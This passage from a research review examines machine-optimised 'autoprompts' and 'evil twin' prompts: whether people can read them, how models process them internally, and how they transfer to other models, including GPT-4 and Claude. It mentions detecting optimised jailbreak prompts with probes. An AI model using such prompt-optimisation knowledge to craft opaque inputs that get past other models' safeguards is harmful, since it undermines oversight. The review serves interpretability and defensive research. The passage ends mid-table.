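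A computer program could do much the same by marking the last token and any other token whose FastText representation is close to that of a word in the continuation. If its choices had as few substitutes as the experts' choices, the study would show only that important tokens tend to be related to the output. That would still be a useful finding about autoprompts, but it would not show that people can read them.

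The rest of the claim also goes beyond the evidence. Yes-or-no labels do not rank tokens, so they cannot show that anyone found the *most* influential ones. The number of substitutes a token has is different from its influence. A token may have no substitute because every replacement changes one minor word in the continuation, while another may have several synonyms even though deleting it would change the continuation's whole subject. The annotators had designed the study, so the results do not show how well anyone else would do.

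The results support the narrower claim that when experts know the output, the tokens they consider important tend to have fewer substitutes than the others. This is some evidence that autoprompts are not completely opaque.

### Guessing how a machine labels an image

Researchers have tested people's predictions more directly with images. Some search methods produce "fooling images", which look meaningless to people but which an image classifier confidently labels as a familiar object. Like autoprompts, these images are generated to produce a particular output, whether or not people can understand them.

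Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that a machine had labelled a set of images and asked them to guess its labels. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 fooling images, each with two options, the machine's label and a label taken at random from another image. Participants chose the machine's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance.

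For most of the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone emphasised the share of participants who did better than chance, which was always above 80%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and got quite different results by calculating how often participants chose the machine's label.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement with the machine | Chance |
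|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static, 8 options | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, 9 options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
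| Altered 3D objects, 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

In the task with 48 labels, a participant needed only two matches in 48 images to count as above chance, and half of those with one match counted too. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of participants would have passed this test by guessing at random. None of the 335 people who did the task, across its two versions, agreed with the machine on half or more of the images. They agreed with it about five times as often as chance would predict, so they had picked up something, but they still disagreed with it about nine times out of ten.

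Dujmović and colleagues argue that people were using superficial features, such as colour, to rule out unsuitable labels. To test this, they chose ten of the images and gave participants more difficult alternatives. For example, the machine labels one image with a bright orange curve as a volcano. The alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can all have a similar feature. Participants agreed with the machine 28.5% of the time when the alternatives were difficult and 49.8% when they were random. Chance was 25% in both cases.

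How often people agreed with the machine also depended on the choice of images. For ten kinds of object, the researchers took the fooling images that people considered most and least like the object. The machine was equally confident about both, but people's agreement with it was well above chance on the first set and below chance on the second. The researchers also generated new static-like images for two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18. People did no better than chance on either of these sets, and no individual image produced agreement significantly above chance.

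Many fooling images contain something that people can use, and Zhou and Firestone showed that not all of them are unrecognisable. But the same person can appear to understand the machine well or hardly at all, depending on the images and the wrong answers offered. Zhou and Firestone also acknowledge that people probably could not identify the machine's labels without some idea of the options.

Annotators in the labelling study had even more help, because they saw the right continuation from the start instead of having to choose it from two or 48 possibilities. The image results suggest that their performance could drop sharply if they weren't shown the continuation, although images and text are too different for the same percentages to apply.

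People could also predict a machine's response without having the same response themselves. Researchers disagree about how susceptible human vision is to adversarial images. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that no true adversarial examples are known for people, while *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that small changes designed for machines affect people too. Reading an autoprompt requires only predicting how the model will continue it, without feeling an urge to continue it the same way.

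### Predicting what a language model will do

Research on explanations uses a more demanding standard called simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's behaviour. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this in two ways. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, then predict the output for a changed version of that input.

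Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates on two classifiers, one for film reviews and one for data about people's incomes. The students predicted the model's output before and after seeing explanations from one of five methods, which gave 2,166 responses. Right and wrong model outputs were equally common, so students could not succeed by always giving the correct answer to the task. In the counterfactual test, half of the changes to the input left the model's output the same.

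Most explanations had no clear effect. LIME, a method that estimates the weight of each feature, raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.8. Explanations based on similar known examples raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, with a margin of 8.6. For film reviews, the changes ranged from a drop of 1.9 points to a gain of 3.8, and none was statistically significant. The margins are wide, so some methods may have helped more than the study could detect.

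One of the reviews shows why knowing the important word may not be enough. The classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and an explanation method called Anchor identified "bittersweet" as the word behind this rating. The students then had to predict the rating of a version that began "A teary film" and had two other words changed. The explanation did not cover reviews without "bittersweet", so they could not use it to make this prediction. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 answers correctly predicted that the rating would become negative. Similarly, someone could correctly mark "Phoenix" as important in an autoprompt without knowing what the model would write if "Toronto" replaced it.

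People's impressions of the explanations were not a good guide to accuracy either. Students rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, which is compatible with no relation. Feeling that one understands an autoprompt may be equally poor evidence of understanding it.

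Other studies have found clearer benefits. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants edited texts to make a classifier less confident. Those who could see the word weights of a simple classifier lowered its confidence by over 13 points more than a control group did. When they later worked without the weights, their advantage fell to 3.0 points. They evidently used the weights while they could see them but learned only a little that they could apply to new texts. The labelling study resembles the stage when the weights were shown, because the answer was always visible.

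In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested explanations that language models wrote for their own answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a changed version of the question. The explanations improved predictions by both people and language models that acted as judges, but the size of the improvement depended on the judge and on how the researchers had changed the question. Accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points on average for the weaker judge model and 15 for the stronger one, which already predicted better without explanations.

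These judge models are attractive because studies with people are slow and expensive, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can bypass the explanations they are supposed to use. The problem could be worse with autoprompts. A language model might predict the continuation correctly because the string affects it the same way it affects the original model, and this would not show whether people can read the string.

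### A better test for autoprompts

No newer study seems to test people on autoprompts. Melamed and colleagues (2025) ask whether optimised prompts are "truly uninterpretable", but they examine the tokens and the model's internal processing rather than what people can work out.

A better test would show people the autoprompt without its continuation. They could first describe what they expect the model to write, then choose the real continuation from several options. The wrong options should be hard to rule out. For the autoprompt with "autoimmune" and "antibodies", most people could choose "attack the body's own tissues" over a phrase about a railway. They would need to understand more of the prompt to choose it over other medical continuations that also fit after "they".

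A second task could test whether people understand what individual tokens do. Participants would again see only the prompt. The researcher would name a swap, such as "Phoenix" to "Toronto", and ask whether and how it would change the continuation. Rakotonirina and colleagues have already run these replacements, so the answers are available.

Most replacements change the continuation, so a participant who always predicted a change would score about 97% on a random sample of swaps. Half of the swaps should therefore leave the continuation the same, as in Hase and Bansal's test. The researcher should also balance the swaps by position, because otherwise participants could do well by predicting a change whenever the swap is near the end.

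A researcher could test the claim about the most influential tokens by asking participants to rank the tokens of each autoprompt before seeing the output. The researcher could then compare their rankings with influence scores, both with and without the last token, and with the choices of a simple program that always favours late tokens and familiar words. Pruned natural passages would be a useful control, since people may also struggle to predict how a model continues an ordinary sentence with most of its words missing.

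The participants should include people who have never seen an autoprompt. Experience may improve accuracy, as it did over just eight trials in Zhou and Firestone's experiment with static-like images. The four researchers who labelled autoprompts for the central study had probably read a great many by then. Testing newcomers before and after practice with feedback would show whether people can learn to read autoprompts.

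## What the model does internally with an opaque prompt

Two prompts can lead to the same output through different internal computations. Tests that only change the prompt cannot rule this out, so some researchers have recorded what happens inside the model. They found differences between autoprompts and natural prompts at every stage. It is less clear whether the model processes autoprompts in a special way or whether the differences arise simply because the tokens are different.

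### Accuracy, perplexity and attention

Kervadec and colleagues seem to have made the first detailed comparison. They ran OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b on fact-retrieval tasks, such as naming the continent a place is on, using natural prompts, five-token autoprompts and continuous prompts. Each continuous prompt consisted of five vectors that the OptiPrompt algorithm could adjust without having to match any token. The researchers kept only tasks in which each kind of prompt had at least one version with an accuracy above 10%, which left 24 tasks for OPT-1.3b and 21 for OPT-350m.

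| OPT-1.3b | Natural | Autoprompt | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.8% | 46.1% | 58.0% |
| Perplexity of the prompt | about 400 | about 30,300 | not defined |
| Entropy of the output | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Attention score | 30.8% | 28.7% | 29.4% |

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for the model to predict. A value of 400 means each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 400 equally likely options. A model that had learned nothing and gave all 50,265 tokens in OPT's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,265, not much higher than the average for autoprompts. A few extreme prompts can distort this average, since the middle 95% of autoprompts range from about 2,000 to 911,300. But even the bottom of that range is above 1,480, the top of the range for natural prompts.

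The machine-generated prompts also led to output with lower entropy, which means the model concentrated its probability on fewer tokens and was more confident in its answers. Kervadec and colleagues call this better calibration, but they acknowledge that entropy alone does not show whether the confident answers are correct.

The attention score is the smallest share of attention values that adds up to 90% of the total. A low score means that the model attends mainly to a few tokens. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that machine-generated prompts lower the score, but the evidence comes mostly from OPT-350m, where the average scores were 34.4% for natural prompts, 30.0% for autoprompts and 23.2% for continuous ones. In OPT-1.3b, the three averages are almost the same, and scores for individual prompts of every kind vary far more than the averages do.

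### Which units become active

The feed-forward update in each layer has two steps. The network first calculates a long list of intermediate values, called units, and then uses them to work out what to add to the state:

u = f(x · Kᵀ + b_K)

update = u · V + b_V

Here x is the state at one position, u is the list of units, f is a fixed non-linear function, and the other letters stand for numbers the network learned in training. K determines which patterns make a unit active, and V determines what an active unit adds. Earlier research found that some of these units encode particular facts and that editing them can change a model's answers.

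To compare two prompts for the same task, Kervadec and colleagues inserted every subject, such as every place name, into both. They counted a unit as active for a prompt if its value was above zero for more than 20% of the subjects. The activation overlap is then

overlap = units active for both prompts / units active for at least one

If two prompts activate 300 units each and have 100 of them in common, the overlap is 100 / 500, or 20%.

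Across both models, the average overlap was 33% to 66% for prompts of the same kind and 13% to 26% for prompts of different kinds. If both prompts in a pair activate the same number of units, prompts of the same kind share about 50% to 80% of their active units, and prompts of different kinds share about 23% to 41%.

Some of this gap probably comes from the tokens themselves. Two natural prompts for the same task often share words, while an autoprompt may share none with them. In OPT-1.3b, prompts with more similar embeddings also had more similar activity, with a correlation of 0.65 among natural prompts and 0.89 among autoprompts. A useful control would be a pair of natural prompts that have the same meaning but no words in common, such as a prompt and its translation.

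The measure also counts every active unit, whether or not it affects the answer. Prunable tokens presumably activate units too, so measuring the overlap again after pruning would show how much of the difference comes from them.

Different topic words do not fully explain how the units differ between kinds of prompt, however. Kervadec and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the kind of prompt from the units in a single layer. They trained the OPT-1.3b classifiers on 18 tasks and tested them on six others, so that a classifier could not succeed by recognising units for, say, geography. At every layer, accuracy was well above the 50% expected by chance, and it was usually very high. On average, 99.6% of the classifiers' weights were zero, so they relied on few units. Some units therefore seem to respond to autoprompts whatever the task.

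Overlap in active units also barely predicted the output when the researchers compared natural prompts with autoprompts. For OPT-1.3b, the correlation between sharing active units and giving the same answers was 0.60 among natural prompts and 0.61 among autoprompts, but only 0.13 between natural prompts and autoprompts. A natural prompt and an autoprompt can evidently agree on many answers without activating many of the same units.

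### What the typical units respond to

Kervadec and colleagues then looked for units typical of each kind of prompt. A typical unit had to be among the 20% that this kind activated most often and among the 20% that each of the other two kinds activated least often. It also had to be in the top quarter by gradient, so a small change in it would have a relatively large effect on the probability of the model's answer.

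To find out what these units respond to, the researchers ran the models on Wikipedia text and listed the 500 vocabulary items associated with the strongest activity in each unit. They then found the items most typical of each kind of prompt using local mutual information, the same score used to rank kept and deleted tokens in the pruning study.

| | Natural | Autoprompt | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
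| OPT-350m: number of units | 14 | 4 | 58 |
| OPT-350m: examples of items | "why", "noticed", "really" | "handler", "iterator", "json" | "println", brackets, rows of slashes |
| OPT-1.3b: number of units | 6 | 4 | 238 |
| OPT-1.3b: examples of items | "undermines", "remain", "will" | "early", "complex", "capital", unusual characters | "endif", unusual characters |

In OPT-350m, the units typical of autoprompts respond to many programming terms, although the tasks have nothing to do with programming. In OPT-1.3b they respond to more ordinary words, but to few grammatical words or inflected verbs. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that only natural prompts activate a "genuinely linguistic circuit".

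Four units per model are limited evidence for this conclusion. The researchers repeated the analysis with looser criteria and more units and got similar results, so the pattern may be real. But the method selects the units that differ most and ignores everything the prompts have in common. A unit's list of words may also be a poor guide to its role. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a single unit often helps represent several unrelated things. A unit that responds strongly to "json" in Wikipedia text could do something else in a prompt about continents.

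Kervadec and colleagues do not know how such units help produce the right answer. They suggest that many units together may push the output towards the right subject, through connections that arose by chance in training.

### The same search on untrained networks

Kervadec and colleagues ran the same search on three untrained copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights. This tested whether choosing among 50,265 tokens for each of five slots was enough to get the right answers from any network with a suitable architecture. The autoprompts scored 0% in nearly all cases. Continuous prompts did slightly better, but at best they made the network give the most common answer to every question.

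Autoprompts therefore depend on something the model learned in training, but the check does not show what. It could be the model's ordinary knowledge of words and facts, or a side effect of training that plays no part in processing normal text.

### What a probe can detect

Melamed and colleagues looked for internal differences between evil twins and their natural prompts in models with up to 3 billion parameters. These pairs allow a closer comparison than the task prompts because the search selected each twin to produce nearly the same outputs as its natural prompt. The researchers recorded the model's internal state at the last token after every layer, then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from that state whether the prompt was natural or machine-generated.

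They first ranked the dimensions of the state, which are the individual numbers in the list, by how much they differ on average:

Δⱼ = average of dimension *j* over natural prompts − average of dimension *j* over autoprompts

The probes are called sparse because they used only the few highest-ranked dimensions. They still separated the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy. Probes trained to separate natural prompts from other natural prompts or from random ones had accuracy close to chance.

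The result for random prompts is surprising, since a random string should be at least as unusual an input for the model as an autoprompt. If the result is correct, the probes detect something specific to optimised prompts and not just gibberish. But the paper gives few details about the random prompts, so the result is hard to interpret.

The last token may explain part of the high accuracy. An English sentence usually ends in a full stop, while one of the twins for Pythia-1.4B ends in "?).". In the first layers, the state at the last position is still close to the last token's embedding, so a probe could succeed there by recognising an unusual ending, even if the model processed the rest of both prompts in the same way. Comparing only pairs that end in the same token would avoid this problem.

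A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the difference. Suppose the state has two dimensions, *a* and *b*, and the model's score for the next token is 3*a*. A natural prompt leads to the state (2, 1) and its twin to (2, −1). A probe on *b* can tell the two apart every time, but *b* has no effect on the score, which is 6 for both.

Melamed and colleagues suggest that a similar classifier could detect optimised jailbreak prompts before the model has finished processing them. This would work even if the model didn't use the difference. But to find out whether the model's output depends on the difference, researchers have to alter the difference itself.

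### Setting the distinctive dimensions to zero

Melamed and colleagues set the highest-ranked dimensions to zero in one layer at a time and measured how much the model's ten most probable next tokens changed. They expected larger changes for autoprompts, because earlier studies had found them more sensitive to token changes.

Zeroing these dimensions did far more damage than zeroing random ones, so they matter for the output, unlike *b* in the example. In most layers, zeroing them did about as much damage on autoprompts as on natural prompts, though in some models the effects differed in the first and last layers.

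This seems to be evidence against a separate pathway for autoprompts, but the test is not decisive. The ranking may mix dimensions that are more active for autoprompts with others that are more active for natural prompts. If each kind of prompt relied on its own half of the list, zeroing the whole list would harm both equally. Zeroing each half separately would show whether this happened.

Some dimensions may also have large values for any text. They could easily show a large average difference between the two kinds of prompt, and zeroing them would disrupt almost any calculation. Random dimensions are a poor control for this because most would have smaller values. A better control would be dimensions with equally large values but little difference between the two kinds of prompt.

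### Predictions layer by layer

A model normally turns its state into token probabilities only after the last layer. Melamed and colleagues applied this final step to the last token's state after every layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. They then calculated the KL divergence between the predictions for each natural prompt and its twin at each layer.

In instruction-tuned models, the predictions were similar in the early layers, moved apart gradually in the middle layers and came together sharply in the last few. In base models, they tended to differ more from the start but also came together near the end.

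The agreement at the end is expected, because the researchers kept only twins whose final outputs were fairly close to those of the natural prompts. The two predictions became similar only late, which is more informative because it suggests that a natural prompt and its twin do not quickly turn into the same internal representation of a request.

However, the final step is suited to the state after the last layer, and middle layers may store information in a different form. The step could produce different predictions from two middle-layer states that contain the same information about the topic, so the divergence in the middle layers doesn't prove separate processing.

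The difference between base and instruction-tuned models may also come from a chat template, though the paper does not make clear whether the researchers used one here. With a template, both inputs would end in the same token, so the states at that position would start out identical. In base models, the two prompts often end in different tokens, so their states would differ from the first layer.

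### Strings that keep the original words

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies another kind of string found by search: a garbled version of a text from which a model can reconstruct the original. The search starts with the original words in random order, mixed with exclamation marks, so the result usually contains many of those words. One garbled sentence about a girl who collects starfish still includes "collected", "starfish" and "arms".

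Duan and colleagues deleted one token at a time from garbled maths problems and measured how far each deletion moved the final layer's state at the last position. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, deleting a word that came from the original text usually moved the state further than deleting an added token. They conclude that the model filters out noise and picks out keywords.

The added tokens may not all be noise, though. The researchers also asked the two models used in the search questions about short texts on invented subjects. The models answered 93% correctly with the original texts, 90% with the garbled versions and 48% with the shuffled words and exclamation marks the search started from. The search must have improved the strings by reordering the words, adding useful tokens, or both.

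They also argue that the model puts the keywords back in order. As evidence, they used the model's final step to turn internal states into tokens. In one example, the original sentence was "Brandon sold 86 geckos last year" and the keywords were "twice geckos year before last sold Brandon He". The decoded text begins "brandon He sold he 86 sold twice", which puts "Brandon" before "sold" again but leaves the rest jumbled. Because the model predicts the next word at each position, the decoded words may be those predictions and not a reconstruction of the sentence.

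In another test, the researchers added the same question to the end of both the original and the garbled text. The model's internal states for the two inputs became more similar as more of the question followed, which they interpret as the model working out the right order from context. But in a decoder-only model, later tokens cannot change the states at earlier positions, so the comparison presumably includes states from the question itself. Those would become more similar partly because the question is the same in both inputs.

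We can learn little from these results about autoprompts whose search began with arbitrary tokens, because the researchers supplied the keywords. When they barred the original words from the search, the strings worked much worse. Still, the study makes it plausible that a model can use a few relevant words in a string of mostly irrelevant ones.

### Ordinary processing or a separate pathway

In 2023, Kervadec and colleagues concluded that autoprompts take a different pathway through the network. Rakotonirina and colleagues later concluded that autoprompts arise from the way models process language in general. All three researchers behind the 2023 paper also worked on the later one, which cites the pathway result but does not explain how the two conclusions fit together.

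Rakotonirina and colleagues base their conclusion on changes to the input. Like opaque prompts, natural passages tolerate many deletions, contain fillers and key tokens, and depend heavily on their last token. The model therefore responds to both kinds of prompt in similar ways, but this doesn't show that it processes them with the same units.

Identical behaviour can have different causes inside a network. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small networks trained to track whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers looked for the smallest group of units that carried the answer by copying the units' values from a run on one sequence into a run on another. The group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The study compared separate networks rather than one network given two kinds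 of input, but identical behaviour could have different causes in that case too.

Differences in internal activity are not conclusive evidence of a different calculation either, because the same calculation can look different on different inputs. The best way to check is to analyse circuits, the parts of a network that account for most of its performance on a task. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this for harmless autoprompts, but circuit research on ordinary tasks shows that structural differences can easily mislead.

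In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had Pythia models copy a token from earlier in the prompt. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model should produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training text and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and had different connections. Yet connections found only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped with the others, and a shared core was enough for at least 99% of the performance in all but the smallest model. The same method did find a difference in function when the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, so it can detect such a difference.

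Evil twins contain rarer tokens than natural prompts, so token frequency alone could explain some of the differences inside the model. The copying study does not show whether this is true for the OPT models, because it compared connections between large components rather than the individual units inside them.

A low overlap score also doesn't rule out equal performance. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two subnetworks of GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that could each perfectly pick the right one of two names to complete a sentence when the rest of the network was switched off. The two subnetworks shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1% by the formula Kervadec and colleagues used for units. But Chen and colleagues penalised their search for choosing the same connections twice, whereas Kervadec and colleagues recorded which units became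 active. The activity in the OPT models did differ, and it is still an open question whether the models found the answer in a different way.

### How both conclusions could be true

A question in French, the same question in English and a line of computer code would presumably activate many different units, though all three are ordinary text for a model trained on such material. An autoprompt's separate pathway could likewise consist of units that respond to code and unusual characters, while the network combines their effects by the same general rules it follows for any text. The last token would still matter most, a few words would supply the topic and many others would make little difference.

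This would not support the stronger claim that only natural prompts use a linguistic circuit. For that, researchers would have to show that natural prompts depend on a particular set of units and that autoprompts still work without those units.

Model size may also explain part of the disagreement. The overlap between different kinds of prompt tended to be higher in OPT-1.3b than in OPT-350m, and the units typical of autoprompts responded to more ordinary words. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that larger models may process different kinds of prompt more alike. Rakotonirina and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-6.9B, which is about five times the size of OPT-1.3b, so the gap could be smaller in that model. But two models are not enough to establish a trend, and neither team measured activation overlap in a model the size of Pythia-6.9B.

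The prompts differ as well. Kervadec and colleagues studied templates that had to work for many subjects. Their autoprompts gave the right answer much more often than the natural prompts did, so some of the internal differences may reflect different answers. Comparing only cases where both prompts gave the same answer would remove this problem. The evil twins come closer to such a comparison, and the probes still distinguished them from natural prompts.

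Continuous prompts should carry little weight here. They produced the most extreme results in the OPT study, but they do not have to correspond to vocabulary tokens, and whether they can be read as text is a separate problem. In most of the classifier tests, continuous prompts were easier to distinguish from autoprompts than autoprompts were from natural prompts. Evidence about continuous prompts may therefore make autoprompts look more unusual than they are.

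A more direct test would transfer internal states between autoprompts and natural prompts. In one of the central study's autoprompts, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changes the end of the continuation from "Arizona" to "Canada". A researcher could run a natural prompt about Phoenix and, in a middle layer, replace the states at its last few positions with those from the Toronto version of the autoprompt. If the model then wrote "Canada" in an otherwise normal sentence, this would indicate that the later layers can use information from the autoprompt in the same form as information from ordinary text.

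Success in the last layers would be weak evidence, because the state there already largely determines the next token. Failure in a middle layer would be ambiguous, since the information about Toronto might still be at an earlier position. The researcher should therefore make the same exchange between two natural prompts, one about Phoenix and one about Toronto. If that exchange worked from an earlier layer than the exchange with the autoprompt, that would be good evidence that the model represents the two kinds of prompt differently up to that point.

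## Whether opaque prompts work on other models

Testing an autoprompt on other models, called a transfer test, gives indirect evidence about whether people can read it. Language models differ in their weights and often in their vocabularies, but they learn from similar kinds of human-written text. An autoprompt that works only on the model used to find it may exploit a quirk of that model, such as an under-trained token. If it also works on models from other developers, its effect more likely comes from something they all learned, mostly from text that people can read too.

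A prompt can also fail to transfer because of tokenization rather than meaning. One AutoPrompt template contains the string "publishedtoon", which the source model may process as "published" and "toon". A model with a different vocabulary may split the string elsewhere and so receive different tokens.

### Searching with two models

In *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, Rakotonirina and colleagues searched for fact-retrieval templates on each of 15 models and tried them on the others. Accuracy usually fell. Templates found on BERT-base were right 50.1% of the time on BERT-base, 47.0% on BERT-large, 32.3% on T5-large and 4.7% on the smallest GPT-2. The drop on GPT-2 is smaller than it looks, because even templates found on that model were right only 11.4% of the time on it.

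To find more general templates, the researchers used the two-model search described earlier, in which one model proposes tokens and another chooses among them.

The table shows how many of the strings in each set of templates are real English words, defined as strings that occur at least 1,000 times in a large web corpus. The last column shows the average accuracy on the 12 models that were not used in any of these searches.

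| Source of templates | Real words | Accuracy on 12 other models |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 81.7% | 25.5% |
| T5-large | 71.9% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2 medium | 68.8% | 18.2% |
| BERT-base and T5-large | 86.0% | 28.4% |
| BERT-base and GPT-2 medium | 88.6% | 25.7% |
| T5-large and GPT-2 medium | 73.3% | 15.0% |
| People | 99.4% | 21.1% |

BERT and T5 together produced the templates that transferred best, about three points ahead of those from BERT alone. On T5-large, these templates did better than the ones found on T5-large itself (44.5% against 42.0%). But adding a second model doesn't always help, since templates from T5 and GPT-2 together did worse than those from either alone.

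The templates that transferred best contain more English words than those from BERT alone. However, the search that used BERT and GPT-2 together produced the most word-like templates, and these transferred hardly better than BERT's own. By Rakotonirina and colleagues' FastText measure, the templates from BERT and T5 were less close in meaning to human-written ones than those from BERT alone, although they had expected more general templates to be closer. Real words may therefore help mainly because different models are more likely to keep a common word whole, and not because the template makes more sense.

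All the accuracies in the last column are low. Only the templates from BERT and T5 beat 26.9%, the accuracy from always giving the most common answer, and some of what transfers may be a bias towards that answer. Still, opaque templates from BERT did better on unfamiliar models than human-written templates, so they can't depend only on features specific to BERT.

### Evil twins on commercial models

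Melamed and colleagues ran a broader test in *Prompts have evil twins*, giving 100 evil twins found on Vicuna-7B to 14 models. GPT-4 rated each response 3 if it answered the original instruction faithfully, 2 if it got the general idea and 1 if it was completely wrong. The table shows about half of the models.

| Model | Rated 3 | Rated 2 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 8 | 17 |
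| Vicuna-7B (source) | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 71 | 24 | 5 |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 64 | 28 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 8 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 5 | 59 |

The twins worked almost as well on several unrelated models as on Vicuna. On every model except Claude 3 Haiku, more than half of the twins got the top rating. Newer models have since superseded all of these, so the figures are weak evidence of how current systems would respond.

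The rating is a much looser standard than the KL divergence that the search minimised. Any good account of star formation would earn a 3 for the star-formation twin, even if the original instruction would almost never produce that text. The test therefore shows that the twin still conveys the request to the new model, but not that it gives the same distribution of outputs as the original instruction.

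GPT-4 and the Claude models got many 1s and few 2s. Perhaps they often replied that they didn't understand the message, which would count as a complete failure. In that case, the differences between models partly reflect how they were trained to handle strange requests rather than how much they could extract from them.

### Words left over from the starting point

These twins are also problematic as evidence because the search for each began with a readable question that GPT-4 had written, and they may transfer because parts of that question remain. One twin is almost word for word GPT-4's question about the phrase "I see not the waves but the hand of God", so any chat model could answer it. Both the twin and the question have a KL divergence of 1.2 from the original instruction, so the search achieved practically nothing.

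Melamed and colleagues also ran searches that began with arbitrary tokens, and published the resulting twins for the same instructions. Comparing these with the other twins shows which words can't be left over from a search's starting text. The figures in brackets are KL divergences from the original instruction.

| Original instruction | Legible parts, arbitrary start | Legible parts, GPT-4 start |
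|---|---|---|
| When were atomic weapons first used? | "Cuando", "nuclear", "использова" (7.5) | "Use", "first ever atomic", "iroshima" (4.4) |
| How can cities become more eco-friendly? | "ways", "city", "clean" (9.7) | "making a city more eco" (3.6) |
| Give 5 examples of common family values. | "family principles common" (12.3) | "Five examples of", "common family values" (2.2) |

"First ever atomic" and "making a city more eco" come straight from GPT-4's questions. For the last twin, GPT-4 had asked for "examples of widely accepted family values", so the words "Five" and "common" did not come from its question. The search independently recovered these two ideas in the original instruction.

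The twins that started from arbitrary tokens also contain relevant words. "Cuando" is Spanish for "when", and "использова" is most of the Russian verb for "use". Someone who knows both languages could read the first twin as "when, nuclear, use", which is close to the original question. Some of what looks like gibberish to an English speaker is therefore a list of keywords in several languages, which models trained on those languages could probably interpret.

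Leftover words are thus a plausible explanation for much of the transfer, but not necessarily all of it. The researchers tested only the twins with a GPT-4 start on other model families. Running the other twins on the same models would show how much the starting point matters. Another useful control would keep the leftover words and replace everything else with random tokens.

The same data could test whether English words help twins transfer to other models. Melamed and colleagues also made twins from a reduced vocabulary, which left out about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens because they rarely or never occur in English text. These twins came about as close to the original instructions as the others did. If they transferred better, that would support the idea that a wider range of models can use real words.

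### Transfer between model sizes

For the Pythia models, Melamed and colleagues started every search from arbitrary tokens, so leftovers can't explain the results. They found twins for 100 English sentences on each of seven sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and measured each twin's KL divergence on the other six. They summarised transfer as

ratio = KL on the new model / KL on the source model

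The researchers conclude that prompts transfer very well from larger models to smaller ones, but worse in the other direction. Twins found on the smallest model had an average divergence of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on the largest, which is about 2.1 times as high. For twins found on the largest model, the average was 19.7 on that model and 18.0 on the smallest, or about 0.9 times as high.

The ratio exaggerates this difference because the search was less successful on the largest model, so its twins started with worse scores. A fairer comparison is between the transferred twins and twins found on the new model itself. By that standard, the large model's twins were 4.7 worse on the small model (18.0 against 13.3), and the small model's twins were 8.7 worse on the large one (28.5 against 19.7). Transfer to the smaller model still worked better, but even there a typical output was about 100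 times less likely than with a twin made for that model.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that, among the 15 models in the AutoPrompt study, templates from larger models tended to lose more accuracy when used on other models. The correlation was 0.6, and they could not explain it. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) cites earlier work in which optimised prompts transferred from small models to larger ones but not the other way round. These studies used different kinds of prompt and different measures, so there is no general rule about model size yet.

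The Pythia results are also weaker evidence about shared human language than transfer between different developers' models would be, because all Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order. If a rare token in that data has an odd effect on one of them, it could easily have the same effect on the others.

### Garbled text that other models can use

Duan and colleagues made transfer a goal of the search itself. For a natural text *S*, they looked for a garbled string *x* from which two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, could write *S* when told to translate *x* into natural language. Leaving out the sum over several versions of the instruction, the search maximised

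log P_Mistral(S | x, instruction) + log P_Vicuna(S | x, instruction)

In each round, both models proposed single-token swaps. The program turned every candidate back into text so that each model could split it into its own tokens, then kept the candidate with the best combined score. The two models could restore the original exactly for 56% of the short factual texts and 66% of the maths problems.

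The researchers then gave models a garbled text followed by a normal question about it. One test, SynContextQA, has 100 short texts about invented companies and people, so a model can't answer from memory. The other, SimGSM8K, has 100 fairly easy maths problems. As a baseline, they used the shuffled words and exclamation marks that the search started from.

| Test and models | Original text | Shuffled words and "!" | Garbled text |
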